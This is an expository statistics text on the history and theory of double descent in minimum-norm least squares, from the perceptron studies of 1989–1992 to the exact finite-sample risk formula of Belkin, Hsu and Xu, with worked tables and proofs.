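Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, at the French company Thomson-CSF, studied how to learn a Boolean function, whose output takes only two values. They coded these values as ±1, fitted them by minimum-norm least squares, and classified a new input by the sign of the prediction. Their experiments on artificial data appeared in *Linear and Nonlinear Extension of the Pseudo-Inverse Solution for Learning Boolean Functions* (1989). According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), these experiments already produced a learning curve with two descents and showed that regularization helps. In *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (1989), Vallet, Cailton and Refregier linked the poor performance on new data to the spread of the eigenvalues of the training inputs'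 covariance matrix. Up to scale, those eigenvalues are the squared singular values of X, so this is close to the modern explanation.

Opper, Kinzel, Kleinz and Nehl replaced the experiments with a calculation in *On the Ability of the Optimal Perceptron to Generalise* (1990). A perceptron is a model neuron that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels random examples, and a "student" has to recover the rule from them. They used statistical mechanics to find the student's error in the limit of infinitely many inputs. As Loog and colleagues describe the result, the pseudoinverse student does worst at α = 1 and improves as soon as α moves away from 1 in either direction.

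The perceptron of optimal stability, a different student, had no peak. It places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example, much as a support vector machine does. The peak therefore comes from fitting labels by least squares, and a linear classifier trained in another way can avoid it.

### The eigenvalue spectrum

Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991), in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, studied how long gradient descent takes to train a linear neuron, which depends on the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n. For independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, and for large n and p with α = n/p, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − 1/√α)² to (1 + 1/√α)². If α is below 1, a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues are zero. The interval runs from 0.25 to 2.25 at α = 4 and from 0.002 to 3.8 at α = 1.1, and its lower end reaches zero at α = 1.

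Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest nonzero one. Since each step passes through all n observations, Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, multiply this ratio by α to get the learning time. The learning time is about 1,940 at α = 1.1, 68 at α = 2 and 34 at its minimum, α = 5.83. When they trained a neuron with 100 inputs, the learning time had a maximum at α = 1, as predicted, and a minimum between α = 4 and α = 5.

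*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* counts this work among the early observations of double descent, which is generous because the peak is in training time, not in error on new data. The two are closely related, though, since the average learning time and the effect of noise on the predictions both depend on the average of one over the eigenvalue.

### Krogh and Hertz: the linear perceptron with noise

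Anders Krogh and John Hertz, working in Copenhagen, completed the calculation. Their linear perceptron outputs the weighted sum itself, so the problem is linear regression. The teacher is a coefficient vector β of length one, the inputs are isotropic, and the student uses all p of them. In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, they found the spectrum and the error without noise in the teacher's responses. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, they then added noise of variance σ² to those responses.

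For isotropic inputs, the excess risk is the squared length of β̂ − β, and it splits into separate contributions from the eigenvectors of XᵀX/p. Let a be the eigenvalue of one of them, and let u² be p times the squared component of β along it, so that u² averages 1. "Weight decay" is the neural-network name for a ridge penalty. With weight decay of size λ, the excess risk is the average over the p eigenvectors of

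(λ²u² + σ²a)/(λ + a)².

As λ → 0, the solution becomes minimum-norm least squares. A direction with positive a then contributes σ²/a, which comes entirely from noise, and a direction with a = 0 contributes u², which comes entirely from missing signal.

What remains is to average 1/a over the spectrum. Krogh and Hertz give the density of eigenvalues but leave this average as an integral. The inverse Gaussian matrices give its value without integration. For n above p, the average of 1/a is p/(n − p − 1), which tends to 1/(α − 1). For n below p, the nonzero eigenvalues contribute n/(p − n − 1), which tends to α/(1 − α). The results are

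- excess risk = σ²/(α − 1) for α above 1
- excess risk = (1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α) for α below 1.

Both expressions agree with Krogh and Hertz, who found that noise adds an error that grows like 1/(√α − 1) just above the threshold and falls like 1/α far above it. The agreement near the threshold follows from α − 1 = (√α − 1)(√α + 1). Their calculation had noise in the weight updates instead of the responses, but it leads to the same integral. A much later formula in *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles* also reduces to these two expressions when the student uses every input.

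The term 1 − α is the signal that the fit misses, measured as the average squared length of the part of β in the null space of X, which has p − n of the p dimensions. It falls linearly to zero at α = 1. The other term is the noise that the fit absorbs, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1 from either side. Without noise, this model has no peak, and the excess risk falls to zero at the threshold and remains zero for larger α.

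The table uses σ² = 0.2, a value that Krogh and Hertz plotted.

| α = n/p | Missing signal | Noise | Excess risk | Excess risk with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.36 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
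| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Without weight decay, the first descent ends at α = 1 − σ, here 0.55, where the excess risk is 2σ − σ², or 0.69. More data then make the predictions worse, and the excess risk returns to 0.69 only at about 1.29 observations per input. If σ is 1 or more, the error rises from the first observation.

### What weight decay does to the peak

The last column of the table has no peak. Setting the derivative of the contribution from one eigenvector to zero gives the best weight decay, λ = σ²/u². The eigenvalue a drops out. Once one averages over random teachers, a single value, λ = σ², is best for every direction at once, whatever the spectrum. (In terms of the ridge penalty on ‖b‖² used elsewhere, this is pσ².) At this value the contribution of each direction simplifies to σ²/(σ² + a), and averaging over the spectrum gives

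excess risk = ½ [1 − α − σ² + √((1 − α − σ²)² + 4σ²)],

which falls steadily as α grows. Later authors proved related results about tuned ridge penalties.

Weight decay removes the infinity even when λ is badly chosen. At α = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the optimal λ gives an excess risk of 0.36. A λ of 0.01, which is twenty times too small, gives 0.95, still a visible bump, and a λ five times too large gives 0.48.

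Krogh and Hertz (1992), in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, also report that when the teacher makes errors, the student's error on new data starts to rise after a finite training time, and that a weight decay equal to the noise variance suppresses this rise. A student that starts from zero weights has an average error of 1 in each direction and ends with an error of σ²/a in a direction with eigenvalue a, so the error ends higher than it began wherever a is below σ². Gradient descent fits the directions with small eigenvalues last, so stopping early leaves them mostly unfitted.

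Below the threshold, the error also depends on the starting weights, because gradient descent never changes their component outside the span of the training inputs. If the student starts from random weights with the same norm as the teacher's, the noiseless error is 2(1 − α), compared with 1 − α when it starts from zero. With α below 1/2, its predictions are then worse than always predicting zero. The smooth behaviour on the left of the peak is therefore a property of the minimum-norm solution, not of interpolation in general. Any weight decay, however small, eventually removes what remains of the starting weights.

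### How rigorous the averaging is

The calculation averages over training sets and then replaces the actual spectrum with its large-size limit. The averaging is exact for the ±1 inputs that Krogh and Hertz used. Swapping two inputs or flipping the sign of one leaves the distribution of the training data unchanged, so the average error depends only on the length of β.

The second step is a physicist's argument, which uses an eigenvalue density that Krogh and Hertz took from their earlier paper with Thorbergsson. Marchenko and Pastur had proved the same limit in 1967, but convergence of the spectrum alone doesn't quite prove the step, because a few eigenvalues near zero can dominate an average of 1/a. Bai and Yin's 1993 theorem on the smallest eigenvalue fills that gap for typical samples when α is not 1.

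The excess risk at α = 1 is infinite in the large-size limit, but not always at finite size. With ±1 inputs, the expected excess risk of the pseudoinverse solution at p = n is finite for every n, because there are only finitely many possible design matrices of a given size. With Gaussian inputs, it is infinite at finite n too. The limit is also inaccurate near the threshold when samples are small. For 40 Gaussian observations and 20 variables, it gives an excess risk of σ², close to the exact value of 1.05σ², but for 38 variables it gives 19σ², half the exact value of 38σ².

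### A peak without errors in the labels

The teacher in the setting of Opper and colleagues makes no mistakes, but the pseudoinverse student's error still peaks because no linear function can reproduce a sign. If z is standard normal, the best linear approximation to its sign is √(2/π) z, which accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of the label. The other 36% acts as noise in the fit.

With this split, the linear analysis also gives the misclassification rate for Gaussian inputs. If the student's weights make an angle θ with the teacher's, the student misclassifies a share θ/π of new inputs. The large-size limit of cos²θ is 2α(1 − α)/(π − 2α) below the threshold and 2(α − 1)/(2α + π − 4) above it. The error rate starts at 50% (chance level) with no data, falls to 33% at α = 0.62, and returns to 50% at α = 1. It then falls to 21% at α = 2 and 11% at α = 5.

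### Raudys and Duin: the Fisher classifier

Pattern recognition researchers found the same peak in Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that separates two classes by multiplying the difference between their means by the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix. That matrix has no inverse when there are too few observations, so the "pseudo-Fisher" classifier uses the pseudoinverse instead. Loog and colleagues treat this classifier as equivalent to minimum-norm regression on the class labels.

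Raudys and Duin analysed this classifier in *Expected Classification Error of the Fisher Linear Classifier with Pseudo-Inverse Covariance Matrix* (1998). They assumed that each class is Gaussian and worked with finite samples, but their formula is approximate. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes its three terms. One measures how well the data determine the class means, and another measures the loss from working in fewer dimensions than the inputs have. Both shrink as n grows. The third reflects errors in the estimated eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Below the threshold it increases with n, because each new observation adds an eigenvalue to estimate. Many of these eigenvalues are small, and the classifier divides by them. The balance between the three terms makes the error fall to a minimum and then rise to a peak near n = p.

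This account is less precise than Krogh and Hertz's, but it applies to finite samples and covers the error rate, which is what users of a classifier care about.

### What these analyses left out

None of these works contains an exact finite-sample formula like that of Breiman and Freedman. The linear calculations also have no omitted variables, since the student receives every input that the teacher uses. Krogh and Hertz remark that noise in the responses can stand in for a target the student cannot represent. This is the same idea as residual variance, except that their σ² does not depend on p.

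Their formulas are therefore hard to use for choosing p. For example, they don't tell an analyst with 40 observations whether to add a 60th variable. Collecting more data moves the analyst along the curve for the same problem, but changing p also changes the problem, because a teacher of length one then spreads its weight over a different number of inputs.

*The Shape of Learning Curves* shows how the two views fit together by mapping the error of the pseudo-Fisher classifier for every combination of sample size and number of dimensions used. The example has two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, and each dimension contributes equally to the distance between the means. Fixing the number of dimensions gives a learning curve, fixing the sample size gives a curve of error against the number of variables, and both curves cross the same ridge of high error. Pattern recognition researchers did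 eventually study the second kind of curve. Loog and colleagues credit Duin with the first examples on real data, in 2000, and cite experiments by Skurichina and Duin (1998) in which adding purely random variables improved the classifier at n = p.

### Overlooked or unknown?

In the paper that named double descent, Belkin and colleagues suggested that the behaviour "may have been historically overlooked", though they acknowledged some earlier observations in neural networks, including one by Bös and Opper from 1997. Loog and colleagues objected in a letter to the same journal that the curve "has not been overlooked historically", and listed the work of Vallet, Opper, Duin and others.

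The letter is right that, for minimum-norm least squares, researchers had seen the peak by 1989 and had a theory of both sides of the threshold by 1990. It understates its case by leaving out Breiman and Freedman, as well as Krogh and Hertz, whose calculation is the closest to the modern one. These omissions also count somewhat in favour of Belkin and colleagues, because they show that specialists could still miss relevant work from a neighbouring field thirty years later. The letter acknowledges that the 2019 paper went well beyond least squares, to two-layer neural networks and random forests.

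The early authors mostly saw no reason to work beyond the threshold. Krogh and Hertz extended their argument to nonlinear networks and concluded that "good generalization should not be expected" with fewer examples than weights, which was the common view at the time. This was a reasonable conclusion from their own model. Even at a noise variance of 0.04, the excess risk with fewer observations than inputs never goes below 0.36, nine times the noise variance, while two observations per input bring it down to 0.04. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* similarly credits the physicists with the first observations and later work with recognizing their significance for modern machine learning. The older papers are now among the standard citations. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (2026), for example, lists Opper and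 colleagues, Raudys and Duin, and the letter next to the papers of Belkin's group.

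## Belkin, Hsu and Xu: an exact formula for any number of variables

The physicists' formulas cover both sides of the threshold, but only for large samples and only when every relevant variable enters the fit. Belkin and colleagues removed both restrictions for isotropic Gaussian inputs. Their formula gives the risk for any n and p and holds the model's D variables fixed as p changes, so an analyst with 40 observations can use it to decide whether to add a 60th variable.

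### The theorem

The analyst picks a set T of p variables without looking at the data, computes the minimum-norm least-squares coefficients for them, and sets the other D − p coefficients to zero. Let β_T hold the true coefficients of the chosen variables. The residual variance σₚ² is σ² plus the sum of the squared omitted coefficients, as before. If σ² is positive, the risk is

- σₚ² (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ n − 2
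- infinite for p = n − 1, n and n + 1
- ‖β_T‖² (1 − n/p) + σₚ² (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2.

The first line is the 1983 formula, and the last line is new. When p = D and both n and p are large, the last line reduces to Krogh and Hertz's result plus σ², but it holds at every finite size and allows for omitted variables.

Below the threshold, the risk depends on the coefficients only through the residual variance. Above it, the risk also depends on the coefficients of the fitted variables, because the shortest solution misses part of their signal.

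### Proof above the threshold

Write X for the n by p matrix of the chosen variables, and let η = y − Xβ_T be the part of the training responses that these variables do not explain. As in the 1983 analysis, the entries of η are independent Gaussian variables with variance σₚ², and η is independent of X. At a new input the unexplained part again has variance σₚ², so

risk = σₚ² + E‖β_T − β̂_T‖².

**Splitting the error.** Substituting y = Xβ_T + η into β̂_T = X⁺y gives

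β_T − β̂_T = (I − X⁺X)β_T − X⁺η.

The matrix X⁺X projects onto the row space of X, the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span. So (I − X⁺X)β_T lies in the null space of X, and X⁺η lies in the row space. These two vectors are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the error. We call ‖(I − X⁺X)β_T‖² the missed signal and ‖X⁺η‖² the absorbed noise.

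Rotating isotropic Gaussian inputs does not change their distribution, so the row space is equally likely to point in any direction. The squared length of a unit vector's projection onto the row space therefore has the same mean for every unit vector. Over p perpendicular unit vectors, these squared lengths add up to the trace of the projection matrix, which is n, so each averages n/p. The projection of β_T then has mean squared length ‖β_T‖² n/p, and the missed signal averages ‖β_T‖² (1 − n/p).

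**The absorbed noise.** For p ≥ n, X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, and so

‖X⁺η‖² = ηᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹η.

Because η is independent of X and its entries are uncorrelated with variance σₚ², the mean of the absorbed noise is σₚ² times the expected trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. This matrix has an inverse-Wishart distribution with mean I/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2, and its n diagonal entries have infinite mean at p = n and p = n + 1. The absorbed noise therefore has mean σₚ² n/(p − n − 1), which completes the proof.

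The theorem is easy to check by hand for one observation. With one input x and response y, the shortest solution is xy/‖x‖². It recovers β_T only along x, one direction out of p, so on average it misses a share 1 − 1/p of the signal. The absorbed noise adds η²/‖x‖² to the error, and ‖x‖² is chi-square with p degrees of freedom, so the mean of this term is σₚ²/(p − 2). Both terms agree with the theorem.

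Lafon and Thomas reproduce the proof in their tutorial but leave out the inverse-Wishart step, the only one that needs more than geometry. The result used in that step predates 2019. Cook and Forzani (2011), in *On the mean and variance of the generalized inverse*, derived the first two moments of the pseudoinverse of XᵀX for p > n, also by combining inverse-Wishart moments with an invariance argument. The trace of the pseudoinverse's mean is the factor n/(p − n − 1).

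### The noise term as a mirror image

Below the threshold, the absorbed noise is σₚ² p/(n − p − 1). Above the threshold, it is σₚ² n/(p − n − 1), which is the same expression with n and p swapped. For the same residual variance, fitting 20 variables to 40 observations and fitting 40 variables to 20 observations therefore absorb the same amount of noise on average, 20/19 of that variance.

The symmetry comes from the singular values of X. For a given X, the expected absorbed noise is σₚ² times the sum of 1/sₖ² over the min(n, p) singular values sₖ. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, and transposing an n by p matrix of independent standard normal entries gives a p by n matrix of independent standard normal entries.

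The symmetry extends from the mean to the whole distribution. The derivation that gave the distribution of the error below the threshold works here too, with rows and columns exchanged. The squared length of η is σₚ² times a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom, and the factor that depends on its direction is the reciprocal of a chi-square variable with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The absorbed noise is therefore distributed as

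σₚ² χ²ₙ / χ²ₚ₋ₙ₊₁,

with independent numerator and denominator. The corresponding law below the threshold, which Leeb adapted from Breiman and Freedman, has χ²ₚ / χ²ₙ₋ₚ₊₁ in its place. At p = n the two laws coincide.

Missed signal has no counterpart below the threshold, so the risk curve as a whole is not symmetric.

### Variables chosen at random

Drawing a curve from the theorem requires specifying which variables enter at each p. Belkin and colleagues first choose T uniformly at random from all subsets of size p. The chosen variables then account for a fraction p/D of the signal on average, whatever the individual coefficients are. Their example has n = 40, D = 100, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Each risk in the table is the sum of the three components to its left and the noise variance σ².

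| p | Omitted signal | Missed signal | Absorbed noise | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0 | 25.08 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 24.80 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The risk rises from the first variable up to the threshold, then falls all the way to p = 100. It stays above 1.04, the risk of always predicting zero, until p reaches 73. An analyst with 59 variables would benefit from adding a 60th, which lowers the risk from 1.64 to 1.57, but would benefit more from using all 100.

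Omitted and missed signal add up to 0.60 in every row from p = 42 down. This holds generally. On average the omitted signal is ‖β‖²(1 − p/D) and the missed signal is ‖β‖²(p − n)/D, so their sum is ‖β‖²(1 − n/D), which does not depend on p. Forty observations reveal 40 of the 100 directions, and a larger random set of variables only moves signal from the omitted column to the missed one. For p ≥ n + 2 the risk can be written as

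‖β‖² (1 − n/D) + σ² + (‖β‖² (1 − p/D) + σ²) · n/(p − n − 1).

Only the last term changes with p, and both of its factors shrink as p grows. The second descent is therefore due entirely to a drop in absorbed noise. This noise drops partly because the singular values move away from zero and partly because fewer variables are omitted, and omitted variables act as noise in the fit.

### Why the first descent is missing

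Below the threshold, an added variable lowers the risk only if it removes more than a fraction 1/(n − p − 1) of the current residual variance. A randomly chosen variable removes ‖β‖²/D on average, from a residual variance that averages ‖β‖²(1 − p/D) + σ². With SNR for the signal-to-noise ratio, the condition becomes

D (1 + 1/SNR) < n − 1.

This condition does not depend on the number of variables already in the fit, so below the threshold the risk either falls with every added variable or never falls. Whatever the signal-to-noise ratio, the condition can hold only if D is smaller than n − 1, and then the fit runs out of variables before it gets near the threshold. In the example, D would have to be 37 or less for the condition to hold. Under random selection, this model therefore cannot produce a curve with two real descents.

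Belkin and colleagues call the first descent "degenerate" because the best p below the threshold is zero. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) uses the same word for the curve in a Fourier model with randomly selected variables.

### When the full model wins

When D is larger than n + 1, the risk rises up to the threshold and falls after it, so its minimum is at one of the two ends, p = 0 or p = D. Predicting zero has a risk of ‖β‖² + σ². The full model has a risk of

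‖β‖² (1 − n/D) + σ² (1 + n/(D − n − 1)).

Compared with predicting zero, it recovers signal worth ‖β‖² n/D and absorbs noise worth σ² n/(D − n − 1). The common factor n cancels, and the full model wins when

‖β‖²/σ² > D/(D − n − 1).

In the example, the right side is 100/59, or 1.69, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 25, so the condition holds easily. It would hold for any noise variance below 0.59. A second descent does not guarantee a useful model. If σ² were 1, the risk would still fall after the threshold, from 64.8 at p = 42 to 2.28 at p = 100, but predicting zero would give a risk of 2.

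The right side is always above 1, so when there is less signal than noise, the full model never beats predicting zero. The requirement is much stricter when D is only slightly larger than n, because the full model is then close to the peak. For 40 observations and D = 50, the signal-to-noise ratio has to exceed 5.6.

Although the full model wins in the example, it removes only 36% of the error of predicting zero, while an analyst who knew β would remove 96%. Most of the remaining error is missed signal, which no choice of p under random selection eliminates.

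### Variables chosen by size

The picture changes when the analyst knows which variables matter. In the earlier example of "prescient" selection, which has the same n, D, ‖β‖² and σ² and squared coefficients proportional to 1/j², 14 variables gave the lowest risk, 0.119. The theorem extends that curve beyond the threshold:

| p | Risk, ordered by size | Risk, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.12 | 1.40 |
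| 38 | 1.94 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 2.03 | 25.4 |
| 53 | 0.44 | 2.34 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The ordered curve descends twice, but its second minimum, at p = 53, is almost four times as high as the first. The risk then rises again, and adding the 60th variable increases it slightly, from 0.463 to 0.469. The two columns agree at p = 100 because the order of entry no longer matters once every variable is included.

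According to the arXiv abstract, the risk "decreases towards its minimum as p increases beyond n". Belkin and colleagues added the word "sometimes" in the abstract of the journal version. The ordered example shows why this qualification is needed, because its risk falls towards only a local minimum just after the threshold, and the lowest risk overall occurs below the threshold.

The risk falls from 2.03 to 0.44 because of the extra columns themselves, not the signal they add. Variables 43 to 53 carry only 0.3% of the signal, and variables with no signal would have nearly the same effect. Suppose 42 variables carry the whole signal, with n = 40 and σ² = 0.04 as before. Fitting all 42 gives a risk of 1.69. Adding nine variables whose true coefficients are zero lowers the risk to 0.42, because the absorbed noise drops from 1.60 to 0.16 while the missed signal grows only from 0.05 to 0.22. Skurichina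 and Duin saw the same effect in a classifier in 1998.

Adding useless variables stops helping when the missed signal grows faster than the absorbed noise shrinks. The derivative of the risk with respect to p is zero at this turning point, where (p − n − 1)/p ≈ σ/‖β‖, which gives p ≈ 51 here. Beyond it, the shortest solution spreads its weight over so many irrelevant columns that too little remains on the relevant ones. As the number of useless variables grows without limit, the risk rises back toward 1.04, the risk of predicting zero.

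### What "weak features" means

The "weak features" in the paper's title are input variables that are plentiful but individually too weak for an analyst to make an informed choice among them. If the coefficients in the example are all equal, each variable has a correlation of about 0.1 with the response. A correlation estimated from 40 observations has a standard error of about 0.16, so the data hardly help to tell such a variable from a useless one.

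This description combines two conditions that affect the formula differently. One is that we don't know the coefficients, and the other is that they are similar in size. When variables are selected at random, the average risk depends on the coefficients only through ‖β‖², so for a given ‖β‖² it is the same for 100 equal coefficients as for one large coefficient and 99 zeros. Not knowing the coefficients is therefore enough to produce the average curve, whether or not the variables are weak.

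How much prior knowledge of the coefficients would help depends on how even they are. When they are all equal, ordering the variables by coefficient size changes nothing, and the full model is the best choice even for an analyst who knows they are equal. We can use the theorem to find the point at which a well-chosen small model predicts better than the full one. In the next table, n, D, ‖β‖² and σ² are fixed, variables enter in order of coefficient size, and the rate at which the squared coefficients decay varies.

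| Squared coefficients proportional to | Best p below 40 | Risk | Best p above 40 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all equal) | 0 | 1.040 | 100 | 0.667 |
| 1/√j | 4 | 0.992 | 100 | 0.667 |
| 1/j | 11 | 0.638 | 79 | 0.646 |
| 1/j² | 14 | 0.119 | 53 | 0.440 |

Decay like 1/j is close to the break-even point for these values. With slower decay, the large model has lower prediction error than even a small model that takes the variables in perfect order, but with faster decay a small model does better if the analyst knows the order.

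How evenly the signal is spread across the variables also determines whether the average risk over random subsets is close to the risk of individual subsets. In the 1/j² case, the first variable carries 61% of the signal, and a random set of 20 variables includes it one time in five. The risk averages 0.73 for sets that include it and 1.97 for sets that don't. The 1.72 in the random-selection table is the weighted average of these two values.

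Belkin and colleagues measure evenness by μ, the largest absolute coefficient divided by ‖β‖. It ranges from 1/√D for equal coefficients to 1 for a single nonzero one. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t), the signal carried by a random set of p variables differs from its average, ‖β‖² p/D, by at most

‖β‖² ( √( 2(μ² − 1/D) · min(p/D, 1 − p/D) · t ) + 2μ²t/3 ).

The bound comes from a general inequality for sampling without replacement. If there are 10,000 variables and the largest squared coefficient is four times the average, a random set of 2,000 carries between 17.8% and 22.2% of the signal with 95% probability. For the 1/j² example with p = 20, the bound at the same level exceeds 2, which is uninformative because the share must lie between 0 and 1.

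### Using as many variables as possible

Belkin and colleagues conclude from these results that an analyst who cannot choose variables in an informed way may do best to use all of them, even if they outnumber the observations. They add that this avoids having to tune a regularization parameter precisely. They compare this approach with image and speech recognition, where successful models, notably neural networks, use many individually weak features. But a small model can be better in much of science and medicine, where researchers select variables based on their understanding of the underlying process.

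Their example supports the remark about regularization. For the full model, the large-size formulas give an excess risk of 0.627 without a ridge penalty and 0.624 with the best one. Tuning the penalty would barely reduce the risk because the full model is far from the threshold and the noise variance is low. At p = 42, where absorbed noise makes up nearly all of the risk, a penalty would reduce it substantially.

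The comparison with image and speech recognition is looser. The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent and have equal variance, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Above the threshold, the shortest solution depends on Σ, so the formula for the missed signal no longer holds for such inputs. The theorem also requires that T be chosen without using the responses, so it does not cover an analyst who first screens the variables on the same data, or a neural network that learns its features.

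### How far one sample can be from the average

The theorem gives an average over training samples. For a fixed set T and a fixed training sample, the error at a new input has an exact distribution too. The absorbed noise follows the chi-square ratio derived above. The missed signal is ‖β_T‖² times a beta variable with parameters (p − n)/2 and n/2, which is the distribution of the share of a random vector's squared length that falls in p − n of its p dimensions. For a Gaussian matrix the row space is independent of XXᵀ, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

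- missed signal: ‖β_T‖⁴ · 2n(p − n) / (p²(p + 2))
- absorbed noise: σₚ⁴ · 2n(p − 1) / ((p − n − 1)²(p − n − 3)), for p > n + 3.

The variance of the absorbed noise is Leeb's expression with n and p exchanged.

For the full model in the example, the error has a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.069. Nearly all of this spread comes from the missed signal, which varies with the 40 directions the training inputs happen to cover. With ten times as many observations and variables, the standard deviation is 0.022.

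Near the threshold, the mean error is also well above the median on this side. If the coefficients are all equal, the mean error at p = 42 is 25.4 and the median is about 11. At p = 41 the mean is infinite and the median is about 18.5.

Belkin and colleagues did not use these exact distributions. At the suggestion of referees, they added a section of probability bounds. The version in Proposition 2 of the arXiv appendix fixes a failure probability δ and gives ranges for both parts of ‖β_T − β̂_T‖², which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For p > n, the missed signal lies within

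‖β_T‖² (1 − (1 ± a) n/p), where a = √(12 ln(8/δ)/n),

and the absorbed noise lies within

σₚ² · n/(p − n + 1) · (1 ± κc)/(1 ∓ b),

where b = √(24 ln(8n/δ)/(p − n + 1)) and c = √(48 ln(256/δ)/n). The number κ is an upper bound on the ratio of the largest singular value of X to the smallest,

κ = (1 + √(n/p) + r)/(1 − √(n/p) − r), with r = √(2 ln(8/δ)/p).

All denominators must be positive. For p < n there is no missed signal, and the range for the absorbed noise is the same with n and p exchanged.

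To find the range for the missed signal, the proof uses the fact that the distance from a fixed vector to a random subspace has the same distribution as the distance from a random vector to a fixed subspace. The latter is nearly constant in high dimensions. For the absorbed noise, the proof first holds X fixed. The quantity ηᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹η is then close to its mean unless a few directions dominate it, which is why κ appears. The mean is a sum of reciprocals of chi-square variables, and the proof bounds each of them separately.

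These bounds imply that the error of a single fit approaches its average when n and p grow in a fixed ratio other than 1, but they are far too wide for samples of ordinary size. With δ = 0.05 and 2.5 variables per observation, the denominators are positive only with about 160 or more observations, so the bounds do not apply to the example. For n = 4,000 and p = D = 10,000, with ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the bounds place the squared coefficient error between 0.55 and 0.74, while the exact variances give a 95% range of about 0.61 to 0.64.

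### An error in the printed concentration theorem

The main text of the paper states the same kind of result as Theorem 2, with a tolerance ε in place of δ. As printed, it contains a slip. For p < n, it places ‖β − β̂‖² in the range

(‖β_Tᶜ‖² + σ²) (1 + ((1 ± ε)/(1 ∓ ε)) · p/(n − p + 1)),

where β_Tᶜ holds the omitted coefficients. But the proof of Theorem 1 in the same paper uses the identity that the error at a new input is σ² + ‖β − β̂‖². The squared coefficient error does not contain σ², and the printed range does.

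The conflict is clear in a case without omitted variables. Let p = D = n/2 and σ² = 1. For large n, the squared coefficient error is close to p/(n − p) = 1. But according to the theorem, with ε = 0.1, the error falls within the printed range of about 1.82 to 2.22 with probability tending to 1. The range for p > n has the same extra σ².

The left side should be σ² + ‖β − β̂‖², the prediction error for the given training sample. The appendix proof bounds ‖β_T − β̂_T‖² and supports this corrected statement. Proposition 2 does not contain the mistake, but Theorem 2.3, the journal version of the result, still does. The difference is small in the example with σ² = 0.04, and the mistake does not affect Theorem 1 or the risk curves.

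## Inputs that are not Gaussian: Fourier features, a general lower bound and designed peaks

The exact formula for any number of variables relies on three consequences of the Gaussian assumption. The omitted variables are independent of the fitted ones, the row space of X points in a uniformly random direction, and the inverse of XXᵀ has a known mean. Real inputs seldom have any of these properties, so we need to know how much of the curve still holds without them.

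### The Fourier model

Belkin and colleagues studied a second model, for functions on a circle. It uses D equally spaced points and D frequencies. The discrete Fourier matrix F has one row per point and one column per frequency, and its entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1/√D. Its rows are orthonormal, and so are its columns. For a coefficient vector β, the responses at the D points are Fβ.

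Each point enters the training data with probability n/D, and each frequency enters the fit with probability p/D, all independently, so n and p are now the expected numbers of training points and fitted frequencies. The coefficients are also random. They are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1/D, so the expected squared length of β is 1. The risk here is the expected value of ‖β − β̂‖², which leaves out the noise in new responses. Because F preserves lengths, the risk equals the expected total squared error over all D points, and predicting zero everywhere has a risk of 1.

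Belkin and colleagues analysed the model without noise and only for p above n. Xu and colleagues added noise and also covered p below n. In their model, the noise in each response has variance σ²/D and the signal has variance 1/D, so σ² is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance.

Let A be the submatrix of F for the observed points and the fitted frequencies, r its rank, and G = AA*, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The rows of F are perpendicular unit vectors, so the corresponding matrix for the omitted frequencies is I − G. For given points and frequencies, the risk has three parts:

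- The fit can recover only r of the D directions of β, which leaves 1 − r/D.
- The omitted frequencies disturb the fit as noise would, which adds tr(G⁺(I − G))/D = (tr G⁺ − r)/D.
- The noise itself adds σ² tr G⁺/D.

Together they give

risk = 1 − 2r/D + (1 + σ²) tr(G⁺)/D.

As in the Gaussian model, the risk depends on the trace of an inverse. Xu and colleagues find its limit from a theorem of Farrell on the eigenvalues of random Fourier submatrices. As D, n and p grow in fixed proportions, the risk tends to

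- 1 − 2p/D + (1 + σ²) · p(1 − p/D)/(n − p) for p below n
- 1 − 2n/D + (1 + σ²) · n(1 − n/D)/(p − n) for p above n,

and it is infinite at p = n. The table shows the noiseless case for two sample sizes.

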